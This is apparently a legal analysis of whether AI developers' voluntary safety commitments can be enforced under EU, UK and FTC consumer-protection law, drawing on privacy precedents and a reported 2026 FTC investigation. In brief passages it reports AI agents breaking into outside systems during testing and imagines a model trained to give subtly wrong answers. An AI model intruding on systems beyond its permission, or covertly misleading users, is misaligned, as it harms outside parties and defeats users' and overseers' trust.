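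Britain kept a version of this rule after leaving the EU. The current version is in section 226 of the UK Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024), in force since 6 April 2025. Like the EU rule, it requires an effect on the average consumer's decision, and the code's requirement must be verifiable. Its test is whether the trader has any discretion over the commitment, rather than whether the commitment is firm. The trader must also have asserted that it "acts in compliance" with the code, whereas in the EU it is enough for a company to advertise that it is bound.

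The Seoul text fits both definitions of a code fairly well, because it is a set of rules for one industry that no law imposes and that the signatories chose to accept. Every code of this kind is voluntary until a trader joins it, so a company would have a weak argument that it cannot be "bound" by commitments labelled voluntary. The larger difficulty is that few of the individual promises pass the tests of firmness and verification.

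| Seoul promise | Firm, without discretion? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by the Paris summit | Yes, though the company chooses most of the content | Yes |
| Publish reasons for a change of approach | Yes | Yes if the framework changed; hard if only the practice did |
| Explain any role for outsiders (VIII) | Yes, but with no date | Yes |
| Be transparent about implementation (VII) | No, because of the exceptions | Partly |
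| Consider outside evaluations (I) | No | Partly |
| Not develop or deploy above a threshold (IV) | Firm wording, but the company judges the risk | Only with a measurable threshold and published results |

The promise to stop is the most important entry, but it probably fails the British test because the company has discretion over both the threshold and the assessment. It has a better chance in the EU. A developer's framework might set the limit as a score on a particular test, and its own published results might show that a model had exceeded the limit and that no safeguard had brought the risk back down. If the developer released the model anyway, a court would not need to second-guess any judgement about risk. The Seoul text strengthens such a claim because it specifies that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. Vaguer thresholds would make a developer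 safer from this claim, which unfortunately gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

### Who has to be misled

The code rule also depends on what the company told consumers. A signature at a summit is not obviously a commercial practice, which in British law means conduct relating to the promotion or supply of a product. Executives' statements in the government's press release are only slightly closer to being one. A claim on a chatbot's subscription page that its maker follows the Seoul commitments would clearly be one. Most companies make such claims in policy documents and blog posts, and a court would have to decide whether those promote the product.

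It is unclear whether the British rule covers Google's denial that it had broken its promises. The denial implied that Google was complying, which is the assertion that section 226 requires. But Google was answering a journalist, and its lawyers would argue that it was defending its reputation rather than selling Gemini.

The effect on the consumer's decision also matters. In the UK government's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer and competition regulator, describes a trader who joins a code on sustainable wood and displays its logo. The code forbids hardwood from unsustainable sources, but the trader's product contains wood from endangered rainforests. The CMA considers this likely to be a breach if consumers expect members to follow the code and care enough about the requirement for it to affect their decision.

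That example is useful to anyone hoping to enforce an AI safety promise. A table made of unsustainable hardwood does the buyer no physical or financial harm, but the rule still protects the buyer's wish not to contribute to damage elsewhere. Someone who pays for a chatbot may likewise want its maker to have tested whether it would help with biological weapons, even if they don't fear being a victim. But few chatbot users could name the Seoul commitments, whereas many shoppers recognise a label on sustainable wood.

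A claimant would at least not have to find a customer who had read the commitments, because the average consumer is a notional person. According to the CMA's guidance, nobody needs to produce evidence that actual consumers were affected. The relevant decision could be whether to buy a subscription, or something as small as whether to click through to a website.

The British claim over Gemini 2.5 Pro would also face a timing problem. The 2024 Act applies only to conduct from 6 April 2025, twelve days after the release, so the previous regulations, from 2008, govern the release itself. The CMA could perhaps treat Google's continued silence after 6 April as an omission under the new Act, but that would be a very small case.

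### Who could bring a case

In Britain, local trading standards authorities must enforce the rules in their areas, and the CMA may enforce them nationally. Consumers cannot yet use the Act's own right of redress, because the government has not brought section 232 into force. Breaking a code is not a crime in itself, because the Act creates offences for the other kinds of misleading action but not this one. The CMA and the courts can still fine a trader up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the UK government's *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*.

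The directive allows more claimants, because member states must let people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, go to court or to a regulator. A developer that had delayed its own model for testing would have a commercial reason to complain about a rival that had not. A claimant can obtain an order stopping the practice without proving any loss, or intent or negligence by the company.

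Article 12 of the directive also helps with the lack of evidence, which is the main obstacle to enforcing many of the White House promises. A court or regulator can require a trader to substantiate its factual claims, and may treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader cannot. If a developer advertised that outside experts had tested its model, it might therefore have to prove this itself, and a claimant would not need a whistleblower to start a case.

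The code-of-conduct route nevertheless appears to be untested. The parliamentarians' letter was a public appeal to Google, and no court or consumer regulator is known to have ruled on whether the Seoul commitments count as a code of conduct.

A claimant might do better to combine it with the ordinary rules on misleading information. Article 6(1) of the directive covers false or deceptive statements about "the extent of the trader's commitments" and the results of tests on a product, and the CMA's guidance lists both subjects. Neither requires a code. In Britain, a false statement of this kind can also be a criminal offence. The rules on omissions extend to information that arrives too late, which fits the Gemini complaint. But they cover only information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and a court might doubt that people choosing a chatbot need its safety report.

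A company's own safety framework could also count as a code. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance* (2016) reported that the Commission then considered even internal codes of conduct relevant under the directive. But the Commission replaced that guidance in 2021, and the definition refers to "traders" in the plural, which fits a single company's rules less well. If the argument succeeded, claimants could rely on the framework's specific thresholds and procedures instead of the general language agreed in Seoul.

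Annex I of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from claiming to be signatories to a code of conduct when they are not. This ban would cover a developer that withdrew from the Seoul commitments but still advertised itself as a signatory. The case would not depend on whether the commitments were firm or whether the claim influenced consumers.

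## How the Federal Trade Commission came to enforce privacy policies

Unlike European and British consumer law, American federal law has no rule written for voluntary codes. The FTC has reached a similar result by bringing cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, using its general power to act against deception. Kelley Drye's argument that the agency could also enforce AI safety commitments rests largely on those cases.

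### The deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices but does not define them. In October 1983 the FTC (1983) defined them in a letter to the chairman of a House committee, drawing on its earlier decisions. Two commissioners dissented, and a policy letter does not bind judges. But the agency attached the letter to a formal decision the following year, and a federal appeals court later cited it with approval, according to a legal outline by Fair (2019).

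Under the letter, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

The second condition protects companies from unusual interpretations of their claims. The FTC's example is Danish pastry, which a bakery may sell under that name even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark. But a company is liable if its words mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. The FTC does not usually pursue puffery, although it rejected a puffery defence from a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle".

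A company can meet all three conditions without intending to deceive anyone. If a website's lawyers wrote in its privacy policy that it didn't sell users' data, not knowing that the advertising department was selling it, the website would still have deceived its users. Evidence of intent can help the FTC, though, because the agency presumes that a false claim was material if the company knew or should have known it was false.

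The FTC also does not have to prove that a deceptive statement harmed anyone, or even that anyone believed it. The letter treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept", because consumers who would have chosen differently had they known the truth are worse off. This helps the FTC greatly in privacy cases, since hardly anyone reads privacy policies.

A law against misleading statements can also apply to broken promises, though this is less obvious because a company may sincerely intend to keep a promise and later change its mind. The 1983 letter lists the failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, and its examples include sellers that did not honour promises of prompt delivery or money-back guarantees. A policy that stays on a website also usually describes what the company is doing now, so the sentence "we do not sell your data" becomes false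 when the company first sells user data, even if it was honest when written.

### GeoCities and the optional privacy policy

In the late 1990s, no general federal law required websites to have privacy policies. The FTC surveyed commercial websites in 1998 and found that 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about how they handled it.

GeoCities, one of the most popular sites of the time, hosted its members' home pages. New members filled in a form that included optional questions about their income, education, marital status, occupation and interests. According to the complaint reproduced in the FTC's *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1999), GeoCities promised on the form not to share the optional answers with anyone without the member's permission. It gave similar assurances about members' information in general on a web page and in a newsletter, with the word "NEVER"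 in capitals.

The FTC alleged that GeoCities had nevertheless sold, rented or otherwise disclosed the information to outsiders, who used it to target advertising. Some of it came from children, and about 200,000 members were between 3 and 15 years old. GeoCities had also implied that it ran a children's club on the site, when outsiders ran the club and kept the children's details.

GeoCities agreed to settle in 1998, in what the FTC called its first case involving internet privacy. The company had to post a prominent privacy notice, obtain parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under, and give existing members the chance to have their data deleted. It also had to ask third parties that had received members' data to delete it. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing, according to InternetNews' *GeoCities Settles with FTC on Kids' Data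 Complaint*. But once the order became final in February 1999, each violation could cost the company up to $11,000.

The FTC objected to GeoCities selling members' data after promising not to. It did not argue that selling the data was unlawful in itself, so its main charges would have failed if GeoCities had promised nothing. In a later letter, the FTC said more generally that a website may be acting deceptively under Section 5 if it falsely claims to follow its own privacy policy or a set of self-regulatory guidelines.

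This made optional policies enforceable, but it also gave companies a reason not to publish any. The 86% of websites that had disclosed nothing in 1998 faced little risk of this kind of deception claim. AI developers have a similar incentive today, since a detailed safety framework contains more commitments that the FTC could enforce than a general statement of intentions does.

### Gateway Learning and the changed policy

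Companies soon tried to escape their privacy promises by changing their policies. Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics", a line of products for teaching children to read. Its website told parents that it would not sell, rent or loan their personal information without their explicit consent, and would never give outsiders information about children under 13. It also promised to notify customers of any material change to these practices.

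In April 2003 Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with the age ranges and sex of their children. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company posted a new policy on 20 June saying it might "from time to time" give customers' details to reputable companies. It did nothing to draw attention to the change, and it continued to rent out information that parents had provided under the old policy. Gateway suspended the rentals about ten days later. It had earned $4,608 from them.

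The complaint alleged three violations. Renting the data while the old policy was in force made that policy deceptive. Failing to announce the change was also deceptive, because Gateway had promised to announce changes. The third violation was applying the new policy to old data. The website described this practice accurately by then, so the FTC called it unfair rather than deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Parents could not have avoided the new policy, because they had already handed over the information.

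Gateway settled without admitting a violation. According to the FTC's announcement, the company had to give up the $4,608, get customers' express consent before sharing the old data, and stop applying material changes retroactively without consent. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said companies could change their rules, but not after the fact.

Companies can still change their policies for new customers. Gateway, for example, could rent out the details of every customer who signed up under a clearly worded new policy. But the case is an important precedent for AI developers that weaken a safety pledge without announcing it. The practice of quietly changing policies has also returned in AI. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) note in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that companies have been quietly changing their terms of service so that they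 can train models on more user data, and that the FTC has raised concerns about this.

### Claims to follow someone else's rules

GeoCities and Gateway had devised their own promises, but in January 2014 the FTC announced settlements with twelve companies over a promise that two governments had helped to design. The US-EU Safe Harbor was a voluntary programme that let American businesses receive personal data from Europe. Participants had to certify to the US Department of Commerce every year that they complied with seven privacy principles.

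The twelve companies included three National Football League teams, a DNA-testing laboratory and BitTorrent, which provided file-sharing software. Each had let its certification lapse but still claimed to be certified, either in its privacy policy or by displaying the programme's mark. The FTC acted on these false claims alone and did not allege that any of the companies had mishandled data.

The settlements prohibited the companies from misrepresenting their participation in any privacy or security programme run by the government or by a self-regulatory or standard-setting body. The FTC's announcement mentions no payment. The agency approved the final orders in June 2014, according to the law firm Hunton.

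Safe Harbor resembles the White House and Seoul commitments more closely than an ordinary privacy policy does. It was voluntary, governments sponsored it, and companies joined for reasons that had little to do with customer demand. But it had a public register and an annual renewal, so anyone could check whether a company was still a member. Chris Connolly and a firm called Galexia did, and had filed complaints about the same twelve companies in 2013. The AI commitments have no renewal date, and a company that has stopped following them can still accurately say that it signed.

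The FTC had already gone further in 2012, when it treated Google's breach of an industry code as a breach of the law. Google was then under a consent order from October 2011, which settled charges that it had misled Gmail users when it launched its social network, Buzz. The order prohibited Google from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information, or how far it complied with any outside privacy, security or "other compliance program".

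The new case concerned tracking cookies, small files that let an advertising network recognise a computer as its user moves around the web. Apple's Safari browser blocked most of these by default. Google told Safari users that they did not need to opt out of its advertising cookie, because the browser's default setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing". According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012), Google then used hidden code to make Safari act as if the user were submitting a form, one of the few situations in which the browser accepted such cookies. Once Safari had accepted one cookie from Google's advertising domain, it accepted the others, including the tracking cookie.

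Two of the three counts concerned what Google had told Safari users. The third concerned the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code required members to describe on their websites what data they collected and how they used it. Google had said on its website that it was a member and had authorised the group to tell people that it complied with the code. The government alleged that Google had broken the code by not disclosing what it was doing to Safari users, and had therefore misrepresented its compliance.

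Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, which the FTC described as the largest penalty it had ever obtained for violating one of its orders. The penalty was less than six hours of Google's 2011 advertising revenue. Google denied liability, and one commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, objected to a settlement that included a denial. The majority argued in a separate statement that Google's future compliance was more important. A federal judge approved the settlement that November after a brief hearing, according to the FTC (2012).

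### Facebook's second order

Facebook's penalty was over two hundred times larger. A 2012 FTC order prohibited the company from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The FTC alleged that Facebook still let outside app developers collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings.

Two of the allegations in the FTC (2019) announcement are especially relevant to AI commitments. The first is that Facebook removed a warning about this sharing from its main privacy page four months after the order became final, but continued to share the data. The second is that Facebook publicly promised in April 2014 to stop letting developers collect friends' data, but privately gave existing apps another year and continued some sharing until at least June 2018.

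In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, and to accept a new twenty-year order. The order required an independent privacy committee of the board, an outside assessor who could not rely mainly on management's assurances, and a privacy review of every new product. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify the company's compliance personally and faced civil and criminal penalties for certifying it falsely. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, and the dissenters thought it too weak.

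The White House accord of 2026 calls for AI companies to adopt several of the same measures, including outside auditors and an independent board committee. Meta, formerly Facebook, has signed the accord, but it has kept similar arrangements for privacy for years because a court could punish it for abandoning them.

### Small first penalties and few rulings

The $22.5 million and $5 billion penalties were both for alleged violations of earlier orders. GeoCities paid no fine for its original conduct, and Gateway gave up only what it had earned from the rentals. Such outcomes are usual because the civil penalties under a consent order apply only to later violations.

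The FTC can seek penalties for a first offense if a company breaks certain FTC rules, or if it knew the FTC had already found the same practice deceptive in someone else's case. But the statute excludes findings in consent orders, so twenty-five years of privacy settlements give the FTC very little basis for penalizing a first-time offender in AI.

The low cost of settling also helps explain why courts have decided so little. A company that faces no fine has little reason to spend years in litigation, and the FTC gets its order sooner by agreement. When the FTC issues a complaint, it has only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law. No judge decided whether the GeoCities newsletter would have misled a reasonable reader, or whether Gateway's retroactive change was unfair. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases are settlements. An AI developer with a large legal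 budget might prefer to make the agency prove its theory in court.

A consent order can be a heavy burden even without a fine. The FTC's 2011 order against Google requires an independent assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for twenty years, and the FTC must approve each assessor. Google must also keep any documents that call its compliance into question for five years. A similar order on safety testing might matter more to an AI developer than a modest penalty.

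In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed one way for the FTC to recover money. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades judges had also used it to make companies repay customers or give up their profits. The trial court in *AMG* had used it to order a payday lender and his companies to pay about $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the power to grant an injunction does not include the power to order such payments.

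The FTC can still seek refunds after its own administrative case, but it must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This brings back something close to a test of intent, and a developer that stretched the meaning of a vague commitment would have a decent defence. It is also unclear how large a refund for a broken safety promise would be, because nobody knows how much extra subscribers paid because they thought outsiders had tested the chatbot. A subscriber whose chatbot worked well might be entitled to that extra amount.

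*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limited what the agency can order a company to do. LabMD was a medical laboratory whose patient data had leaked through a file-sharing program on an employee's computer. The FTC accused it of unfairness rather than deception. LabMD contested the case, and the FTC ordered it to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. A federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD to stop or start doing anything specific. The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have to invent the content of a reasonable programme and then punish the company for not having followed it.

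Google's 2011 order uses almost the same wording, requiring a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address risks. Google agreed to that wording, whereas LabMD fought it, and the Atlanta court's decisions bind judges in only three states. But if the FTC tried to make an AI developer keep its models "reasonably safe", the developer would cite *LabMD* to argue that the requirement was too vague to enforce. A judge would have even less guidance than in *LabMD*, because AI safety has fewer settled standards than data security.

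The FTC could avoid this problem by writing specific orders. Its 2019 order against Facebook requires the company to encrypt users' passwords and scan regularly for any stored unencrypted. An AI order could prohibit a developer from releasing a frontier model until a specified type of evaluator had run specified tests and the developer had published the results. The developer's own safety framework might supply much of the wording.

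*LabMD* also does not rule out the simplest order, which prohibits a company from misrepresenting what it does. But a developer could comply with that order by dropping its promise, because deception law on its own can only require a company to be truthful about its safety testing, not to do the testing.

### From users' data to everyone's safety

Kelley Drye is right that the form of a promise makes little difference. The FTC built its case against GeoCities from an application form, a web page and a newsletter, and its case against Google partly from instructions for a browser plugin. A blog post about safety testing or a statement that a developer follows the White House or Seoul commitments could support a case equally well. The Google complaint also gives some support to using statements that others made with a company's permission, such as the White House's announcement of the AI commitments,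 although the count on the industry code relied on Google's own website.

The FTC also judges a promise by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary consumer, not on "a contracts lawyer", as Kelley Drye puts it, so careful drafting is less useful to companies. The 2023 White House text has firm headings, such as the commitment to external red-teaming, above much weaker details. Under the 1983 letter, those details might not protect a developer whose customers had believed the heading.

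The 1983 letter also treats an objective claim as implying that the company has evidence for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive even if it turns out to be true. A developer would therefore deceive its customers if it announced that its new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon without having tested for this.

The analogy is weaker in terms of audience. GeoCities made its promise to the people filling in its form, about the information they were about to provide. AI developers made their 2023 commitments at the president's invitation, mostly about risks to the public at large. The FTC judges a statement from the standpoint of the group it targets, which here might be government officials, whom Section 5 is not meant to protect. A developer could make this argument if it had left the commitment in a policy archive, but not easily if it had repeated the commitment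 on its product pages.

Materiality is even harder to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because a business would not pay to advertise something its customers did not care about. But a company that signs a pledge at the White House may be trying to please the president or avoid regulation, so its signature is much weaker evidence of what customers want. The FTC also tends to treat safety claims as material, but its leading example is the safety of Firestone's tyres, which could kill the person who bought them. An AI model that helps a stranger make a weapon endangers its subscribers no more than anyone else.

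According to the letter, the FTC accepts consumers' preferences without asking whether they are objectively justified. The letter's notes also quote a legal treatise that recognises "more-or-less sentimental considerations" as material. A promise to run safety tests could therefore be material if enough customers care about it, for the same reason as the promise about sustainable wood in the British guidance. The FTC would probably need evidence that they care, such as a reliable survey or proof that customers pay more for a model whose maker tests it. The best evidence might come from business customers, since a bank or hospital may have to justify its choice of supplier.

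Privacy breaches are usually easier to prove, too. Marketing calls to Gateway's customers showed that someone had passed on their details, and experts could inspect the cookies that Google had placed in Safari, but a developer's decision to skip a test leaves no trace on a user's computer. The FTC can demand internal documents, as in its 2026 investigation of AI developers, but it first needs some reason to suspect that they would be useful.

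The damage from a broken AI safety commitment may also be impossible to repair. GeoCities could delete its members' data and ask the marketers to do the same, but if an AI developer releases a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download, an order to test the model before release would come too late.

### The order Google already has

Among frontier developers, Google might not get the usual first warning, because it is still under a 2011 order. That order is due to last until October 2031 or until twenty years after the government's most recent court complaint alleging a violation, whichever is later. The government filed the Safari complaint in August 2012, so the order should remain in force until at least August 2032.

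Google's order has an unusually broad ban on misrepresenting compliance. The Safe Harbor orders covered only privacy and data security programmes, but Google's extends to "any other compliance program" sponsored by the government or anyone else. The White House sponsored the 2023 commitments, and the British and South Korean governments sponsored those made in Seoul. If either set counts as a compliance programme, a false claim by Google to be following it would violate the order, and the government could seek civil penalties immediately. The maximum penalty was $16,000 per violation in 2012 and has since risen above $50,000. In the Safari case, the government counted each misrepresentation to a user as a separate violation.

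Google could credibly reply that the order arose from a privacy case and that the only programme it names as an example is Safe Harbor, which had certificates and annual renewals. A list of commitments with no administrator and no procedure for checking compliance looks quite different. A court might well decide that "any other compliance program" means other programmes of the same kind, although the Network Advertising Initiative's code shows that the term extends beyond government certification.

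The FTC would still have to prove that the claim was false. When critics complained about the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google denied that it had gone back on its commitments, which were worded so loosely that the denial would be hard to disprove. If a product page falsely claimed that outside experts had tested every Gemini model before release, the FTC could disprove it much more easily. But this part of the order would cover a claim about Google's own practice only if the claim also implied that Google was complying with an outside programme.

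## The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of AI developers

A developer without an order like Google's would rarely face a fine for a first broken promise, but the FTC can still investigate and sue it. Soon after the White House ceremony of July 2023, Kelley Drye argued that the agency could investigate and sue any company that broke its AI commitments. In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. This is the closest the argument has come to being tested, although no public information shows that the investigation concerns the commitments.

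### The argument of July 2023

Kelley Drye based its argument on the executives' public affirmation of the commitments at the White House and on some of the companies' web pages. It reasoned that the FTC could treat these statements as promises to consumers, as it had treated privacy policies, without a new statute. The firm called at least two of the commitments, on testing and on public reporting, "actionable now".

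No company had broken its commitments on the day of the ceremony. The FTC would have had to wait until one of them released a model covered by the commitments without testing it or reporting on it.

The companies' own web pages matter more to the argument than the ceremony does. According to Kelley Drye, OpenAI posted the commitments and explained their importance, while Google described programmes it had already put in place. Microsoft added undertakings of its own, such as compliance with a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. Google's kind of statement is the easiest to challenge, because a claim about an existing programme is either true or false when the company makes it. Microsoft's reference to an outside standard also helps the FTC, because a court could compare the company's conduct with a published text, although the NIST framework mostly sets general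 aims.

Another of the firm's examples of enforceable voluntary pledges is the FTC's programme under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, in which websites follow industry guidelines that the agency has approved. The analogy to the White House commitments is weaker than it looks, because Congress created that programme by statute and no statute backs the commitments.

Kelley Drye said the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the commitments. More than three years later, the agency has announced no case over them.

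### A missing report and a neglected research priority

Suppose a company that signed the commitments releases its most powerful model yet and never publishes a report on it. The FTC would first have to show that the company's promise to publish one was likely to mislead. If the promise was still on the company's website on release day, readers would probably assume, wrongly, that a report existed or was coming.

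The FTC would then have to show that this reading of the promise was reasonable. The company might reply that the model was not "in scope", but few ordinary readers would know what that phrase meant.

Materiality is easier to show here than for most safety promises. The reports are supposed to cover a model's limitations and suitable uses, so they describe the product the customer is buying. Someone choosing a model to summarise medical records has a practical reason to want that information.

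A case over the commitment to "prioritize" research on societal risks would probably fail at the first step, where the FTC must identify a false claim. Even if a company cut this research to a single part-time post, "prioritize" implies no particular budget, staff or output. The rule about overall impressions wouldn't help, because the headline is as vague as the detail. Consumers might reasonably conclude that the company took the subject seriously, but a court would probably call that impression puffery. Few people probably choose a chatbot for its maker's research agenda, either. The FTC would have a much better chance if the company had quantified its promise.

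### From a confirmed inquiry to a demand for testimony

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over risks to consumers. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the agency had opened the inquiry that summer, so the accord cannot have prompted it. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an unnamed senior official confirmed the FTC was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, described the inquiry as the first major American regulatory action since reports emerged of AI agents going rogue.

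On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which compel recipients to provide documents or testimony before any lawsuit. The press often calls them subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to comment further.

The contents of the demands are less certain, because the published account relies on one unnamed person. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The unnamed source also told Axios that the FTC would later send demands to outside AI organisations and planned to make top executives testify.

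One of those organisations may be the research group METR, which Capelouto and Gold (2026) named as part of the investigation in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, attributed this to a senior FTC official who had spoken to Reuters, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR to analyse incidents involving their AI agents.

The FTC demanded testimony from unnamed Anthropic executives on 26 October, Infobae reported. A spokesperson confirmed the demand to Axios and The Hill, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. CBS News had earlier written of testimony before Congress, but witnesses in an FTC investigation normally testify in private to the agency's staff.

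As of early November, the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony. Infobae pointed out that an investigation is not an accusation.

### Whether the commitments are at issue

No public document shows that the FTC is investigating breaches of the voluntary commitments. The demands are not public, and neither the agency's statements nor Axios' source mentioned the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments or the accord.

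The reported requests would nevertheless suit a case about broken promises. They cover marketing materials, which show what a company told consumers, and records of incidents and safeguards, which show what it did. If the FTC also obtains the companies' safety pages and frameworks, it will be able to compare what the companies said with what they did. But the same requests would also suit a case about privacy, or one about unfairness, which would not depend on any promise.

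The incidents behind the investigation are hard to treat as breaches of the 2023 commitments. AI agents broke into outside systems during testing, and the companies had promised to test their models for dangerous cyber abilities. A developer in that position arguably kept its promise to test but did so carelessly. The FTC's power over unfair practices may suit such a case better, because it does not depend on what the company said beforehand.

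According to Infobae, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, a developer will find it harder to blame a break-in on unpredictable behavior by its system. That would help prove the developer was responsible for an injury, but it would do little to prove that the developer made a false statement.

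### Promises that a company never wrote down

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory under which a developer could deceive its customers without making an express promise. The proposal concerns accuracy, but its reasoning could extend to safety.

The FTC released a nine-page draft policy statement on 1 July after a 2–0 vote, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing and infers from it that they have promised, expressly or by implication, the most reliable answer that their technology and resources allow. A company that steers its model away from that answer without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that accuracy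 becomes the default expectation unless the company discloses another aim. The FTC's main example of pressure to steer models away from accuracy is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says could lead companies to alter outputs to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

The theory might apply to safety if a developer advertises its models as responsibly built and carefully tested. Customers would infer that it tests each new model before selling it, even if its website never says so. If the developer then skipped the tests for one model without telling them, it would have misled them by omission. Hardly anyone reads a safety framework, so it would help the FTC that this implied promise comes from advertising customers do see.

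The theory is harder to apply to safety than to accuracy, though. Customers pay for accurate answers, but testing for biological or cyber risks mostly protects other people, so the FTC would need evidence that customers assume it happens. An implied promise also covers only what customers assume. They may assume that a developer does some testing, but probably not that outsiders do it or finish it before release. The theory might therefore support a case against a developer that had tested nothing, but a case about outside testing would still need an express promise.

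The FTC's theory could even create problems for some safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen is not giving the most accurate answer it can. An open refusal would probably deceive nobody, but a developer that trained its model to give subtly wrong answers to such questions would be secretly steering it. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. A safety framework that described these measures might therefore protect the developer, which would give companies a rare legal reason to publish more. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), however, warns of significant uncertainty for companies trying to reconcile the theory with state law and their internal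 commitments on responsible AI.

BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that consumers understood the marketing the way the agency claims they did.

### The critics' objections

Several critics doubted that "accuracy" is definite enough for a company to promise. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argued that the FTC had misunderstood both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that even express claims about accuracy and fairness cannot be grounds for a deception case. If they are right, a claim that a model is "safe" probably could not be grounds for one either.

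A claim that outside experts have tested a model is different, because documents can prove it false. Sayyed (2026), whose comments TechFreedom also published, treated the law on express, falsifiable claims about AI as settled, citing the FTC's recent cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. IntelliVision, for example, had claimed without foundation that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, according to Cybertechmag's *America's AI watchdog is losing its bite* (2025). These cases make it difficult for a developer to argue that AI is too new for Section 5, but they concerned how well a product worked, so they do not settle whether a promise about the developer's own conduct matters to consumers.

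The privacy group EPIC told the FTC in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that each of the seven original signatories of the White House commitments had "failed to live up to their own commitments". It cited a 2024 MIT Technology Review article and used the claim to explain why states had needed to pass their own AI laws. The claim goes further than the evidence collected by Wang and colleagues, who did not treat missing evidence as proof of a breach. A developer accused of deception would demand that the accuser identify a specific promise, model and date.

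EPIC also objected that the FTC was trying to displace state laws without Congress. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) found little real argument in the draft for displacing them, but called its use of the FTC's power over deception "fairly aggressive". An administration that wants less AI regulation has thus proposed a broad reading of Section 5, and a later Commission could apply the same reasoning to developers' safety claims.

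### Free speech

The ACLU (2026) told the FTC that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models as speech or editorial activity. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three advocacy groups asked the agency to withdraw the draft. They supported action against genuine deception but opposed letting the government dictate speech.

These objections are serious when the FTC wants to judge a model's answers, but they are much weaker against a case about testing, because a court can decide whether a test took place without judging the model's output. The First Amendment also does not protect misleading advertising.

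A developer would do better to argue about where it made the promise. A statement at the White House about how AI companies should behave looks like a contribution to public debate. The same statement on a subscription page would look like advertising, which the Constitution protects far less strongly. Because the companies made the 2023 commitments at the White House, they can argue that they were addressing the government instead of consumers, and that they were speaking about policy instead of selling a product. A company that copied the commitments onto its product pages would weaken both arguments.

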